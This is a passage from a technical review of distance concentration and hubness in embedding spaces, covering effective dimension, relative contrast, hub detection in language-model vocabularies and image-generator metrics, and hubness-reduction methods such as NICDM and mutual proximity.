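The fixed number of points also matters, because a collection that grows fast enough with the dimension can keep its close neighbours. But for points at the corners of a cube, this takes nearly 2^d points, or about 10²³¹ at d = 768.

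### The spread in Gaussian data

For Gaussian vectors, the spread of the distances has a simple formula. Suppose the d coordinates are independent with variance 1. The difference between two vectors then has variance 2 in each coordinate, so the squared distance has mean 2d and variance 8d. The distance itself is close to √(2d), and its standard deviation is approximately

√(8d) / (2√(2d)) = 1

whatever the dimension. At d = 768, distances are therefore 39.2 plus or minus 1, or 2.6%.

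If the variances are unequal, we can rotate the vectors onto their principal components, which changes no distances. With eigenvalues λᵢ, the squared distance has mean 2Σλᵢ and variance 8Σλᵢ². Its standard deviation divided by its mean is

√(8Σλᵢ²) / (2Σλᵢ) = √(2/D)

where D is the effective dimension. The relative spread of the distance itself is about half of this. By a similar calculation, the cosines of random pairs have a standard deviation of about 1/√D after centring.

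| Effective dimension | Relative spread of squared distance | Relative spread of distance | Standard deviation of centred cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 768 | 0.05 | 0.026 | 0.036 |

Distances can concentrate slowly, as in one example from Beyer and colleagues. The i-th coordinate has variance 1/i, so later coordinates add less and less, but the theorem still applies. The effective dimension is only about 32 with 768 coordinates and 126 with a million, at which point distances still vary by about 6%.

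Whitening makes the effective dimension D as large as possible, so it gives Gaussian data the smallest relative spread of distances that any invertible linear map can produce. If 768-dimensional embeddings had a D of 20, whitening raises it to 768 and reduces the spread from 16% to 2.6%.

A shared offset has no such effect, because it cancels in every distance. For unit vectors, the squared distance is 2(1 − cos), so its relative spread is the standard deviation of the cosine divided by one minus the average cosine. Wagh and Singh measured an average cosine of 0.9999 between Mamba states, with a standard deviation of 0.000044. Allowing for rounding of the average, the relative spread of the squared distances is between 0.3 and 0.9. The distances are therefore not concentrated, even though the cosines are almost identical.

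### Why real collections can escape

The simplest exception to distance concentration is a collection whose coordinates all depend on a few underlying quantities. When Beyer and colleagues placed points on a plane inside spaces of up to 100 dimensions, distances behaved as they would in two dimensions.

Durrant and Kabán extended this to noisy data. In their simplest model, each coordinate is a multiple of one hidden factor y plus independent noise:

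xᵢ = aᵢy + noise

Suppose y and the noise are Gaussian with variance 1, and aᵢ is 1 for a fraction f of the coordinates and 0 for the rest. As the dimension grows, the relative variance of the squared distance approaches

2 / (1 + 1/f)²

The effective dimension D of this cloud approaches (1 + 1/f)², where f is the fraction of coordinates that contain the factor, so the result is 2/D again. If every coordinate contains the factor, D stays near 4 however many coordinates there are, and distances never concentrate. If one coordinate in ten contains it, D approaches 121. If the number of coordinates containing the factor stays fixed while the total grows, distances do concentrate.

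They also found that having many hidden factors does not by itself cause concentration. In one simulation with 1,000 factors and multipliers drawn at random between 0 and 3, the distances stayed well spread. Because all the multipliers were positive, the coordinates tended to rise and fall together, and D works out to only about 1.8.

Clusters are another partial exception. In the earlier two-cluster cloud, the average squared distance is about 1,536 within a cluster and 4,608 between clusters, with standard deviations of about 78 and 175, so a query can easily be matched to its cluster. But within a cluster, the standard deviation of the unsquared distance is only 2.6% of its mean. Beyer and colleagues consider it reasonable in such cases to return the whole cluster, but much less reasonable to single out its nearest member. After whitening, the average squared distances are 1,534 within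 a cluster and 1,538 between clusters, with a standard deviation of 78, so distance no longer identifies the query's cluster either.

Real data often has much more contrast than you would expect from its number of coordinates. Beyer and colleagues tested colour histograms of about 13,500 images, reduced to 64 dimensions. For 85% of queries, the median image was more than three times as far away as the nearest one. For Gaussian noise spread evenly across 64 dimensions, it would be about 1.4 times as far away.

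He, Kumar and Chang (2012), in *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search*, measured this more systematically. They define *relative contrast* as

C = mean distance from a query to the collection / distance to its nearest neighbour

with both distances averaged over queries. A value of 1 means that the nearest item is no closer than a typical one. They measured four sets of 95,000 image vectors using two distances: the ordinary Euclidean distance (L2) and the sum of absolute differences (L1).

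| Image vectors | Dimensions | Principal components with 85% of variance | Contrast, L2 | Contrast, L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIFT descriptors | 128 | 40 | 4.23 | 4.78 |
| GIST descriptors | 384 | 71 | 1.78 | 1.83 |
| Colour histograms | 1,382 | 22 | 4.81 | 3.19 |
| Counts of local features | 10,000 | 71 | 1.66 | 1.90 |

The colour histograms have more than three times as many coordinates as the GIST descriptors, but their distances show far more contrast. The number of principal components is a much better guide to contrast than the number of coordinates.

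Durrant and Kabán compared word counts from documents with gene measurements from tumours and suggested that concentration helps to explain why gene data is harder to classify. In the most concentrated gene set, at least half of the other samples lay within 1.3 times the distance to the nearest one, whichever sample they measured from. But that set had only 25 samples, while one text collection had 1,740 documents. If squared distances are roughly Gaussian, the smallest of 24 is about 2 standard deviations below the mean, and the smallest of 1,739 is about 3.4 below. Some of the difference in contrast between the gene and text data therefore comes from sample size.

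The success of nearest-neighbour classifiers on high-dimensional data is further evidence that distances in real collections don't fully concentrate. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (Ting and Zhu, 2021) points out that full concentration would make these classifiers no better than guessing. It mentions low intrinsic dimension as a possible reason this doesn't happen.

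### The choice of norm

Another way to increase contrast is to change the distance. The L_p distance is

(Σ |uᵢ − vᵢ|^p)^(1/p)

where p = 2 gives Euclidean distance and p = 1 the sum of absolute differences. Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim (2001) studied how p affects concentration. He and colleagues cite their conclusion for dense vectors and found the same in simulations, where contrast was highest for p below 1.

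For isotropic Gaussian noise, lowering p increases the relative spread of distances only slightly. At d = 768, the standard deviation of the distances is 2.6% of their mean with p = 2, 2.7% with p = 1 and 3.1% with p = 1/2. All three percentages shrink in proportion to 1/√d, so a smaller p only slightly delays concentration as d grows.

The theory behind this advice assumes independent coordinates with identical distributions, and real collections don't always behave as it predicts. L1 gave more contrast than L2 on three of the four image sets but much less on the colour histograms. Higher contrast also doesn't mean better neighbours. The improvement Parupudi found with absolute differences probably came from reducing the influence of dominant coordinates, not from slower concentration.

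### A correct neighbour with almost no contrast

In *The Curse Revisited*, Vandaele, Kang and colleagues (2022) ask whether the nearest neighbour is correct rather than how much closer it is than other points. They assume that each observed vector is a true vector plus independent noise in every coordinate. The nearest neighbour is correct if it would still be nearest without the noise.

Take a query x and two candidates, y and z, with y truly closer. If the noise has variance σ², it adds about 2σ²d to both squared distances. This addition reduces the contrast, but it cancels when we compare y with z. What can reverse their order is the random fluctuation, which grows only as √d. The outcome depends on the gap

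g = |x − z|² − |x − y|²

between the true squared distances. If no single coordinate difference grows without limit and g grows faster than √d, the probability of the correct order approaches 1. If g grows more slowly than √d, the probability approaches 1/2. But contrast disappears whenever the true squared distances grow more slowly than d. Between these two rates, contrast vanishes and the neighbour is still correct.

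For Gaussian noise with variance 1, and a y that truly coincides with x, their formula for the probability of the correct order reduces to

Φ(g / √(12d + 8g))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Dimensions | True gap g | Extra observed distance to z | Probability that y is closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 300 | 9% | 99.7% |
| 10,000 | 300 | 0.7% | 80% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 2.5% | 99.7% |

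The first and third rows are equally reliable, although the contrast is much lower in the third.

Vandaele and colleagues confirmed the theory with simulations in up to 10,000 dimensions. The contrast tended to zero whenever the gap grew more slowly than d, but the nearest neighbour became almost certain to be the correct one if the gap grew fast enough. They also generated 25 noisy points along a line and tried to recover their order with six dimension-reduction methods. Five of the six improved as the dimension increased when the gap grew faster than √d, and got worse when it grew more slowly. The exception, a neural network called an autoencoder, had trouble converging.

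This shows that nearly equal distances need not make neighbours meaningless. It does not contradict the theorem of Beyer and colleagues, which assumes that the query is independent of the stored points, so none of them is a right answer. A search query usually has a relevant document, and the embedding model was trained to place the two close together. Beyer and colleagues list approximate matches among the cases where a nearest neighbour stays meaningful.

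The result is weaker for a large collection, because the correct item has to appear closer than every other candidate. In the first row of the table, a wrong candidate has a 0.27% chance of appearing closer than y, so with a million such candidates, about 2,700 would be expected to appear closer. The gap would have to rise from 300 to about 560 to reduce that expected number to one. All the tests of the theory also used small artificial datasets, and errors in real embeddings are unlikely to be independent across coordinates.

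The same reasoning applies to whitening. Suppose a query and its relevant document have a centred cosine of 0.3. With an effective dimension of 20, the cosines of unrelated items have a standard deviation of 0.22, so about 9% of those items score higher than the relevant document. With an effective dimension of 768, the standard deviation is 0.036, and 0.3 is more than eight standard deviations above the mean. Concentration among unrelated items would make the relevant one easier to find.

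But whitening usually changes the relevant document's cosine as well. In this example, whitening improves the separation only if that cosine stays above about 0.05. In the two-cluster cloud, whitening removed nearly all the similarity within a cluster, so the loss was far greater than the benefit. Raising the effective dimension therefore helps only when the relevant items lose a smaller fraction of their similarity than the unrelated items lose of their spread.

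### A simulation of retrieval failure

Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, argues that concentration can harm systems that retrieve documents for a language model to use in its answers. Lopez Fune draws 500 random vectors in 2 to 10,000 dimensions from seven kinds of distribution, including Gaussian, Poisson and sparse ones. All the results come from these synthetic vectors, and the study uses no trained embedding model, documents or language model.

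As the dimension grew, cosines and distances concentrated at the rate the theory predicts, and neighbour counts became more lopsided, a sign of hubs. After small perturbations, the lists of retrieved items overlapped less and the top result changed more often. Retrieval also succeeded less often, and the study uses these failures as a proxy for the risk of hallucination, meaning answers that the documents don't support.

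The concentration results are sound but expected, since independent coordinates are a standard example of when distances concentrate. It is much harder to interpret the results on instability, because the paper doesn't give the size of the perturbation or define what makes a random vector relevant to a query.

Its explanation is that the gap between the two best cosines shrinks as dimension grows, so smaller and smaller perturbations can reverse their order. This leaves out that a perturbation's effect on the cosines also shrinks. If the noise is a fixed fraction of the query's length, both the gap and the effect fall as 1/√d, so the stability of the top result should level off. The top result should be less stable in two dimensions, because 500 vectors are packed closely around a circle and a small rotation of the query passes many of them.

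A steady decline would make sense if the noise grew relative to the vectors. Scaling the vectors to length one and then adding the same amount of noise to every coordinate would have this effect, because the length of the noise grows as √d. The study's noise setting may therefore explain part of the decline.

Lopez Fune also describes a trade-off in which removing distributional bias exposes concentration. This is right if "exposes" means "makes visible", since centring leaves distances unchanged and any concentration in them was already there. Whitening, however, can increase concentration. Lopez Fune recommends both whitening and controlling the effective dimension but doesn't mention that they can work against each other. Lopez Fune does acknowledge that semantic structure in real embeddings may reduce the effects.

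### Four measurements

The first measurement is the relative spread, the standard deviation of distances between random pairs divided by their mean. For Gaussian data it should be about 1/√(2D), or 1/(2√D) if the vectors were centred and then scaled to length one. A clear departure from the expected value means the data is not Gaussian, perhaps because of clusters or very unequal vector lengths. If the collection has known groups, the spread within each group should also be measured, since a large overall spread can hide concentration inside the groups.

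The effective dimension D, the second measurement, helps explain the first. A low D with well-spread distances may reflect useful structure or a single rogue dimension, so each coordinate's contribution still needs checking. Measuring D before and after a correction also predicts how far that correction will compress the distances.

The third is relative contrast, computed with real queries and the full collection. Sampling the collection would lower the contrast, because the nearest item in a smaller sample is usually farther away. When a collection of Gaussian noise grows from 1,000 vectors to a million, the contrast rises from about 1.07 to about 1.12 in 768 dimensions, and from about 1.7 to about 2.5 in 20 dimensions.

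A contrast value has to be reported with its formula because definitions differ. Lopez Fune uses (farthest − nearest) / nearest, for which 0 means no contrast. If the nearest distance is 30, the mean 39 and the farthest 45, this gives 0.5, while the definition by He and colleagues, mean / nearest, gives 1.3. Lopez Fune's formula is also sensitive to a single remote item because it uses the farthest distance. If the collection has labelled queries, it is more informative to count how many irrelevant items lie closer to the query than the relevant one does.

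The last measurement is how stable the neighbours are. An analyst adds a little noise to each query vector, searches again, and records how often the top result changes and what share of the first ten stays the same. The noise should be a fixed fraction of the vector's length, measured after centring if there is a large offset, so that results are comparable across models with different dimensions. Real disturbances, such as a paraphrase of the query, a typing error or vectors stored at lower precision, are better tests than added noise.

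Measuring stability can reveal a fragile ranking that the other three measurements miss, or show that a low-contrast collection is safe to search. A stable ranking can still be wrong, for example when a rogue dimension determines it and the same wrong document comes first after every perturbation.

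## Counting neighbours to detect hubs

A search that returns the same results after every small change to a query can still be useless if it returns those results for everyone else's queries too. Counting how often each item appears on other items' neighbour lists reveals this problem directly, whereas measuring distances does not.

### From neighbour lists to a skewness score

To test a collection of n items, an analyst lists the k nearest neighbours of each item and computes every item's k-occurrence, N_k, from those lists. They have nk places in total, so the average k-occurrence is always k, and only the distribution can differ between collections. Hubness is the skewness of that distribution:

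S = (1/n) Σ ((N_k(x) − k) / σ)³

where σ is the standard deviation of the counts. Cubing magnifies large deviations, so a few items with very high counts make S large and positive.

If the lists were filled at random, the counts would roughly follow a Poisson distribution. With k = 10, its skewness would be 1/√10, or 0.32, and only about one item in 22,000 would be an antihub. With k = 1, 37% of the items would appear on no list, so the share of antihubs means little unless k is known.

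Skewness also depends on the size of the collection. Its upper limit for n items is about √n, which is 100 for 10,000 items and 1,000 for a million. It reaches this limit when one item is on every list and the others share the remaining places evenly. Scores are therefore comparable only between collections of similar size, measured with the same k.

A good report gives the skewness, the share of antihubs and the names of the largest hubs, because the right response depends on what the hubs are. An empty page that appears on thousands of lists should be deleted, but a popular reference article may belong there. For a search system, counting over real queries is better than counting over the documents' own lists. With m queries and n documents, the average count per document is km/n.

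### Why central points become hubs

In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) drew sets of 10,000 random points and counted, for each point, how many others had it among their five nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance. They also computed the Spearman correlation between a point's count and its distance from the mean.

| Distribution | Dimensions | Skewness | Correlation with distance from mean |
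|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform in a cube | 3 | 0.12 | −0.02 |
| Uniform in a cube | 20 | 1.54 | −0.80 |
| Uniform in a cube | 100 | 5.45 | −0.87 |
| Gaussian | 3 | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| Gaussian | 20 | 2.06 | −0.88 |
| Gaussian | 100 | 19.21 | −0.87 |

In three dimensions, a point's position hardly affects its count. In 20 or more, the points nearest the mean are on the most lists.

A standard Gaussian in 300 dimensions shows why. Its points lie about 17.3 from the centre, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. Consider a point two standard deviations closer than usual, at 15.9. Other points lie nearly at right angles to it as seen from the centre, so Pythagoras' theorem gives its typical distance to them:

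√(15.9² + 300) ≈ 23.5

For a point at the usual distance of 17.3, the result is 24.5. The distances from one point to all the others have a standard deviation of about 0.9, so the central point is roughly one standard deviation closer.

This advantage applies to nearly every list. With 10,000 points and k = 10, a candidate must be among the nearest 0.1% to appear on a list, which for a typical query means a distance below about 21.8. By a normal approximation, the central point appears on about 80 lists and the point at the usual distance on about 2.

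In three dimensions, a central point is also closer to the others on average, but this hardly increases the number of neighbour lists it appears in. Random pairs are about 2.3 apart, while the tenth neighbour of a point near the centre is only about 0.16 away, so the lists contain only nearby points. In 300 dimensions, average distance does affect the lists, because distances have concentrated.

Radovanović and colleagues prove that, above some dimension, the gap between the two average distances keeps growing. In this example it grows from 0.89 in 20 dimensions to 0.98 in 300 and approaches 1. The proof doesn't derive the skewness of the counts from this gap, so it supports the mechanism but can't be used to predict how strong hubness will be.

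One combination in their simulations, cosine similarity on Gaussian data centred on the origin, produced no hubs. Cosine ignores length, and the data has no special direction.

### Hubness in real data sets

Radovanović and colleagues also measured skewness in 50 real data sets, including gene measurements and word counts from documents, with k = 10. Skewness was 0.09 for a medical data set with 3 coordinates, 0.83 for handwritten digits with 216 coordinates, and 8.80 for film reviews with 11,885 word counts as coordinates. Across all 50 sets, skewness had a Spearman correlation of 0.62 with the number of coordinates and 0.80 with an estimate of *intrinsic dimension*, the number of coordinates needed to describe the data locally.

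They tested this difference by shuffling the values within each coordinate separately, which keeps each coordinate's distribution but destroys the dependence between coordinates. Skewness rose from 0.83 to 5.49 for the digits. It also rose for most of the high-dimensional sets, though it fell to 7.25 for the film reviews. Dependence between coordinates therefore usually keeps hubness in real data below the level that its nominal dimension would allow.

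Projecting the data onto fewer principal components does little to reduce hubness. On three of the real data sets, skewness stayed roughly constant until only a small percentage of the components remained, and then dropped suddenly. By that point, the reduction may also have removed useful information.

In clustered data, hubs tend to lie near the centre of a cluster rather than the centre of the whole collection. For the digits, k-occurrence had a correlation of −0.11 with distance to the overall mean and −0.69 with distance to the nearest cluster mean. The comparison somewhat favours the cluster means, because Radovanović and colleagues chose the number of clusters that made the second correlation strongest.

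### "Bad" hubs

Labels can show whether a hub does harm. Radovanović and colleagues call an item's appearance on another item's nearest-neighbour list *bad* if the two items have different labels. A bad hub has many such appearances.

Hubness did not increase the total number of bad appearances. Across the 50 data sets, the share of bad appearances was almost uncorrelated with skewness (−0.08) but strongly correlated with a measure of how often clusters mixed different classes (0.85). In data sets with a higher intrinsic dimension, bad appearances followed the overall k-occurrences more closely, so a few hubs accounted for more of them.

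This matters for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns a label by a vote among the k neighbours. Giving less weight to the votes of bad hubs improved accuracy on six data sets, although the researchers had selected sets with a relatively high intrinsic dimension and a fair number of bad appearances. But for support vector machines, which learn a boundary between classes, removing bad hubs from the training data lowered accuracy more than removing random points did, probably because many bad hubs lie near the boundary.

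With a labelled retrieval set, an analyst can use the same idea to test a search system directly. The analyst counts how often each document appears in the top ten results for queries to which it is irrelevant. A document with a high count and few relevant appearances is a bad hub.

### Whether dimension or density causes hubs

According to Salvy, Talbot and Thirion's *GICDM* (2026), Low and colleagues argued in *The Hubness Phenomenon: Fact or Artifact?* (2013) that the fundamental cause of hubness is a *density gradient* rather than high dimension. A density gradient is a change in how densely points are packed from one place to another. A point's nearest neighbours tend to lie on its denser side, so points in dense regions appear on more nearest-neighbour lists.

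An edge has a similar effect, because neighbours can only lie inwards. In a unit square, 19% of the area is within 0.05 of an edge. In a 100-dimensional unit cube, more than 99.99% of the volume is that close to a face.

Salvy and colleagues illustrate the argument with 20,000 points in 32 dimensions. Gaussian points produced hubs, but points spread uniformly over a sphere, whose surface has no edge or central point, did not. High dimension alone is therefore not enough to produce hubs. Radovanović and colleagues had already accepted this, citing proofs that hubs don't arise in settings where every position is equivalent.

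The two accounts use "density" in different senses, so they only appear to contradict each other when one places hubs in dense regions and the other in low-density regions. In the 300-dimensional example, density measured as probability per unit of volume is about 15 billion times as high at the central point as at the usual distance from it. Few points lie that close to the centre, though, because the volume there is tiny.

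They also differ on whether more data would help. Low and colleagues argue that a larger sample cannot remove hubness. Radovanović and colleagues discuss a theorem by Newman and Rinott in which the result depends on whether the dimension or the number of points grows first. If the dimension grows first, almost no points appear on any nearest-neighbour list, while the variance of the counts grows without limit. If the number of points grows first, the counts return to the chance distribution. So enough data would remove hubness in principle, but no real collection could be large enough in hundreds of independent dimensions.

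It seems best to treat a density gradient as the cause of hubness and high intrinsic dimension as an amplifier. This also connects hubness with anisotropy. For unit vectors, the average cosine between an item x and the whole collection is x · u, where u is the mean vector. Items closest in direction to u therefore have an advantage with every query. A strong correlation between k-occurrence and x · u suggests that the nonzero mean is producing hubs. Scaling vectors to unit length doesn't remove this gradient, and Salvy and colleagues report that projecting real embeddings onto a sphere does not eliminate hubness.

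### Frequent tokens as hubs in next-token prediction

Hubs can also be correct. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, treated next-token prediction as a search, with a passage of text as the query and the vocabulary as the collection. They gave five language models 50,000 passages of 20 words from each of Bookcorpus, WikiText-103 and Pile10k. Each passage's neighbours were its ten most probable next tokens, and a token counted as a hub if it was a neighbour of at least 100 passages.

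The table gives the results for Pile10k. Accuracy is the share of passages for which the model's top prediction was the actual next token.

| Model | k-skewness | Hubs | Accuracy, first choice a hub | Accuracy, first choice not a hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 53.0 | 540 | 39% | 28% |
| OLMo-7B | 50.2 | 519 | 39% | 29% |
| OPT-6.7B | 53.3 | 536 | 37% | 26% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.3 | 527 | 38% | 27% |
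| Llama-3-8B | 86.9 | 501 | 40% | 31% |

Skewness was above 40 for every model on all three corpora. Pythia's 540 hubs make up about 1% of its vocabulary, but they fill about 65% of the places on the neighbour lists. The five largest hubs are a line break, "and", "the", the comma and "in".

Llama's skewness is about twice Mistral's, which is what we would expect from their vocabulary sizes. If almost all items are antihubs or nearly so, adding more of them raises the skewness in proportion to the square root of the number of items. Llama has about 128,000 vocabulary items, four times as many as Mistral's 32,000, so the difference in skewness is hardly evidence that the models behave differently.

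The k-occurrence of the hubs correlated with how often the tokens occur in the corpus the passages came from, with Spearman coefficients between 0.63 and 0.79. The correlation with frequencies in the other corpora was lower. For Pythia's predictions on Pile10k, the coefficient was 0.71 with Pile10k frequencies but only 0.25 with Bookcorpus frequencies. Nielsen and colleagues conclude that models adapt their frequent predictions to the kind of text.

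Some of that difference comes from how the corpora were prepared. Bookcorpus is all lower case, so a token such as "The" has a frequency of zero there, however often a model predicts it. The difference is smaller in a comparison without this problem. On WikiText-103, Pythia's hubs correlated at 0.70 with WikiText frequencies and 0.64 with Pile10k frequencies.

Checkpoints from Pythia's training show that hubs appeared before the strong correlation with token frequency. After 512 of 143,000 steps, k-skewness on Bookcorpus was already 54.6, but the correlation was only 0.39. It rose to 0.62 by step 4,000 and to 0.72 by the end.

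Across all models and corpora, accuracy was 5 to 11 percentage points higher when the first choice was a hub. This is good evidence that the hubs are not meaningless, but it doesn't prove that hubs improve prediction, because frequent tokens may be easier to predict. The comparison also covers only the first place on each list, while the hub counts cover all ten. Macocco and colleagues came closer to a causal test by zeroing the coordinates that favour frequent tokens, which lowered Pythia-12B's accuracy.

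### What the theorem on probability distance proves

Nielsen and colleagues also argue mathematically that prediction hubs differ from the usual kind. They define the *probability distance* between a passage x and a token y as

d(x, y) = 1 − p(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the model's probability that y comes next. The probabilities over a vocabulary of v tokens add up to 1, so the mean distance is exactly 1 − 1/v, whatever the model's dimension. The variance is the average of

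(p(y | x) − 1/v)²

over tokens and passages. By the converse theorem of Durrant and Kabán, distances can concentrate only if the variance divided by the squared mean goes to zero. With v fixed, this requires the predictions to approach a uniform distribution, in which every token is equally likely. A trained model's predictions are far from uniform, so Nielsen and colleagues conclude that its hubs are not nuisance hubs caused by concentration.

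The algebra is correct, but the conclusion about hubs doesn't follow from it. Neighbour lists depend only on the order of the distances, while concentration depends on their scale. Suppose we turn the Euclidean distances between a fixed number of Gaussian points into probabilities with a softmax over −|x − y|². The order stays the same, so the meaningless central hubs remain. But as the dimension grows, the squared distances spread further apart and the probabilities move away from uniform, so the new distances don't concentrate.

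A limit also gives little information about any particular model. For v = 50,000, even a model that is certain of every next token has probability distances with a relative spread of only 0.45%, because nearly all of them equal 1. Gaussian noise in 768 dimensions has a relative spread of 2.6%. The case for calling the prediction hubs benign therefore depends on which tokens they are and how often they are correct predictions.

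### Hubs among passages and vocabulary rows

People who study language models often compare the vectors of two passages or two vocabulary items, although the model doesn't make these comparisons when it predicts a token. Nielsen and colleagues tested both. For vocabulary items, they used the rows of the unembedding matrix, first with Euclidean distance and then after scaling each row to unit length.

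| Model | Hubs, raw rows | Largest k-occurrence | Hubs, unit length | Largest k-occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 219 | 7,010 | 213 | 480 |
| OLMo | 182 | 16,758 | 2 | 153 |
| OPT | 121 | 49,567 | 131 | 17,868 |
| Mistral | 92 | 15,492 | 42 | 5,908 |
| Llama | 154 | 75,630 | 157 | 9,633 |

One row in OPT is among the ten nearest neighbours of almost every token in the vocabulary. The largest hubs include padding tokens, long runs of spaces, control characters and word fragments, which seem unlikely to be meaningfully similar to thousands of other tokens. A token's k-occurrence has no consistent positive relation to its frequency.

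These hubs appeared even where Nielsen and colleagues found no distance concentration. The distances between rows extended down to zero in OLMo, Mistral and Llama but not in Pythia or OPT. However, this is a weak test for concentration, because a few nearly identical rows can produce tiny distances in a table where most distances are about equal. The relative spread of the distances would be a better measure.

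For passages, they compared the last token's vector in the final layer. With Euclidean distance on Pile10k, k-skewness ranged from 3.6 for OLMo to 43.3 for Mistral. Scaling the vectors to unit length reduced the number of hubs in Pythia from 404 to 156 but made almost no difference in OLMo or OPT. The reported skewness for Mistral after scaling is 70.69 on all three corpora, which must be wrong. Skewness would have that value if the same ten passages filled all 50,000 neighbour lists, giving each a k-occurrence of 50,000, but the largest reported k-occurrence is 596.

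The evidence that these passage hubs are meaningless comes from reading examples. One Pythia hub, a passage citing research on bin packing, was a neighbour of a text about a former student of communication in Brazil. But another of its neighbours, like the hub, broke off in the middle of a list of references. A final-layer vector is specialised for predicting the next token, so two passages can be close because similar tokens should follow, even if their subjects differ. It would take a labelled test to show how many of the neighbours are wrong.

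### Short rows that inflate intrinsic dimension

Scaling rows to unit length reduced the largest k-occurrence in every model's vocabulary table, which suggests that some of the hubs are unusually short rows. *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (Quemy, 2026) reports such hubs in the input tables of several language models. This supports the explanation but doesn't confirm it for the models above, because input and unembedding tables can differ.

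The geometry is an extreme version of the Gaussian example. If ordinary rows have length ρ and point in nearly perpendicular directions, they are about ρ√2 apart. A row close to the origin is only about ρ from each of them, so it is closer to each than any other ordinary row is. In Qwen3.8-27B, the shortest tenth of the rows contains the nearest neighbour of 99.7% of the others.

These hubs distort estimates of intrinsic dimension that use neighbour distances. One such method, TwoNN, takes the distances r₁ and r₂ from each of N points to its two nearest neighbours and computes

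N / Σ ln(r₂ / r₁)

A ratio of 1.1 at every point gives a dimension of about 10, and a ratio of 1.01 gives about 100. If both nearest neighbours are short rows at almost the same distance, the ratio is close to 1 and the estimate is far too high.

Quemy used TwoNN and a related estimator based on five neighbours. The table gives the five-neighbour estimates.

| Model | All rows | Without the shortest tenth | All rows at unit length |
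|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 27 | 10 | 11 |
| Pythia-12B | 122 | 17 | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | 63 | 20 | 17 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 754 | 74 | 34 |
| GLM-4.7 | 71 | 18 | 90 |
| GPT-2 | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| Gemma-4 | 13 | 13 | 13 |

The controls strongly suggest that the short rows are responsible. Removing a random tenth of the rows raised the estimate slightly in most tables. When Quemy put back a random quarter of the short rows in Pythia-160M, the estimate rose from 10 to 26, almost its original value. Gemma-4, whose rows all have the same length, was unaffected.

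Scaling rows to unit length is not always a safe remedy. In GLM-4.7, 485 rows have almost no length and share one direction, so scaling moves them to nearly the same point. Other rows can then again have several of them as neighbours at almost the same distance. Removing the shortest tenth of rows before scaling lowers the estimate to 17.

An earlier study found that the intrinsic dimension of Pythia's table grows with model size, from about 25 to 122. Quemy calls that growth an artefact and describes the corrected values as flat. The correction removes most of the growth, but the estimate still rises from about 10 for the four models up to 2.8 billion parameters to 15 at 6.9 billion and 17 at 12 billion. Scaling the rows to unit length gives almost the same values, so differences in row length don't explain the remaining rise.

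Some short rows belong to tokens the model never saw in training, but these are extreme cases, such as padding rows. In Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, the removed rows had moved as far from their starting values as the other rows had. In GPT-2, the shortest rows tend to belong to frequent tokens.

### Image encoders and the scoring of generated images

Hubs can also distort measures of an image generator's quality. Evaluators often convert real and generated images to embeddings and draw a ball around each real image, with a radius equal to the distance to its k-th nearest real neighbour. They measure *fidelity* by counting the generated images that fall inside these balls, and *coverage* by counting the real images whose balls contain a generated image. A generated hub can fall inside many balls, which can raise the coverage score and make the generator's output look more varied than it is.

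Salvy and colleagues found hubness in the embedding spaces commonly used for this purpose. Among bedroom images embedded with the DINOv2 encoder, one generated image was in the neighbourhoods of 64 real images. They then applied their correction, GICDM, which rescales distances to even out local density. Afterwards, the generated image was in the neighbourhoods of only four real images, which resembled it more closely than the original 64 did on average.

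They also built an artificial case in which every score should be zero. They placed 60% of the real points on one sphere and 40% on another, and drew the generated points from a similar mixture with the radii and proportions swapped, so the two sets never overlapped. In high dimensions, all the standard scores were above zero, because generated points on an inner sphere can be closer to real points on an outer one than those real points are to each other. Short vocabulary rows become hubs for the same reason. With GICDM, the scores stayed at zero.

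A test on ImageNet pictures used *classifier-free guidance*, a setting that normally makes generated images more realistic but less varied. Without correction, guidance unexpectedly raised a coverage score from 0.64 to 0.83. With GICDM, it lowered coverage from 0.79 to 0.55. Hubness is a plausible reason for the original rise, but some of the fall may occur because GICDM also excludes generated images that don't fit the local pattern of the real ones.

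Human judgements give more independent evidence. Salvy and colleagues compared a fidelity score with how often volunteers misjudged whether an image was real or generated. With DINOv3 embeddings, GICDM raised the correlation from 0.82 to 0.95 on CIFAR-10, from 0.67 to 0.82 on ImageNet and from 0.94 to 0.97 on bedroom images. Results on a fourth dataset, which contained faces, were not statistically significant.

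## Correcting neighbour lists for hubs

A hub appears on many neighbour lists because it is fairly close to almost everything. Most corrections therefore compare the distance between two items with the distances typical of each. These corrections need no labels or retraining. The formula depends on whether an item's neighbours come from its own collection, as in clustering, or from a different set, as in a search for images that match a caption.

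### Rescaling distances within one collection

*Local scaling* divides the squared distance between two items by a local scale for each of them:

LS(x, y) = 1 − exp(−d(x, y)² / (σₓ σ_y))

Here σₓ is the distance from x to its k-th nearest neighbour. Feldbauer and Flexer (2018), in *A comprehensive empirical comparison of hubness reduction in high-dimensional spaces*, also describe a close relative, NICDM, which uses the mean distance μₓ from x to its k nearest neighbours:

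NICDM(x, y) = d(x, y) / √(μₓ μ_y)

Suppose item x is at distance 10 from a hub and 11 from an ordinary item y. If the mean distance to the nearest neighbours is 8 for the hub and 10 for both x and y, NICDM rescales the distance to the hub to 10/√80 = 1.12 and the distance to y to 11/√100 = 1.10, so y now ranks above the hub in x's neighbour list.

*Mutual proximity*, which Schnitzer and colleagues introduced in 2012, uses all the distances from each item instead of only the local ones. In a collection of n items,

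MP(x, y) = (number of other items farther than d(x, y) from both x and y) / (n − 2)

and 1 − MP serves as the new distance. A faster version fits a normal distribution to each item's distances and treats the two distributions as independent. MP is then the probability that a random distance from x exceeds d(x, y), multiplied by the same probability for y.

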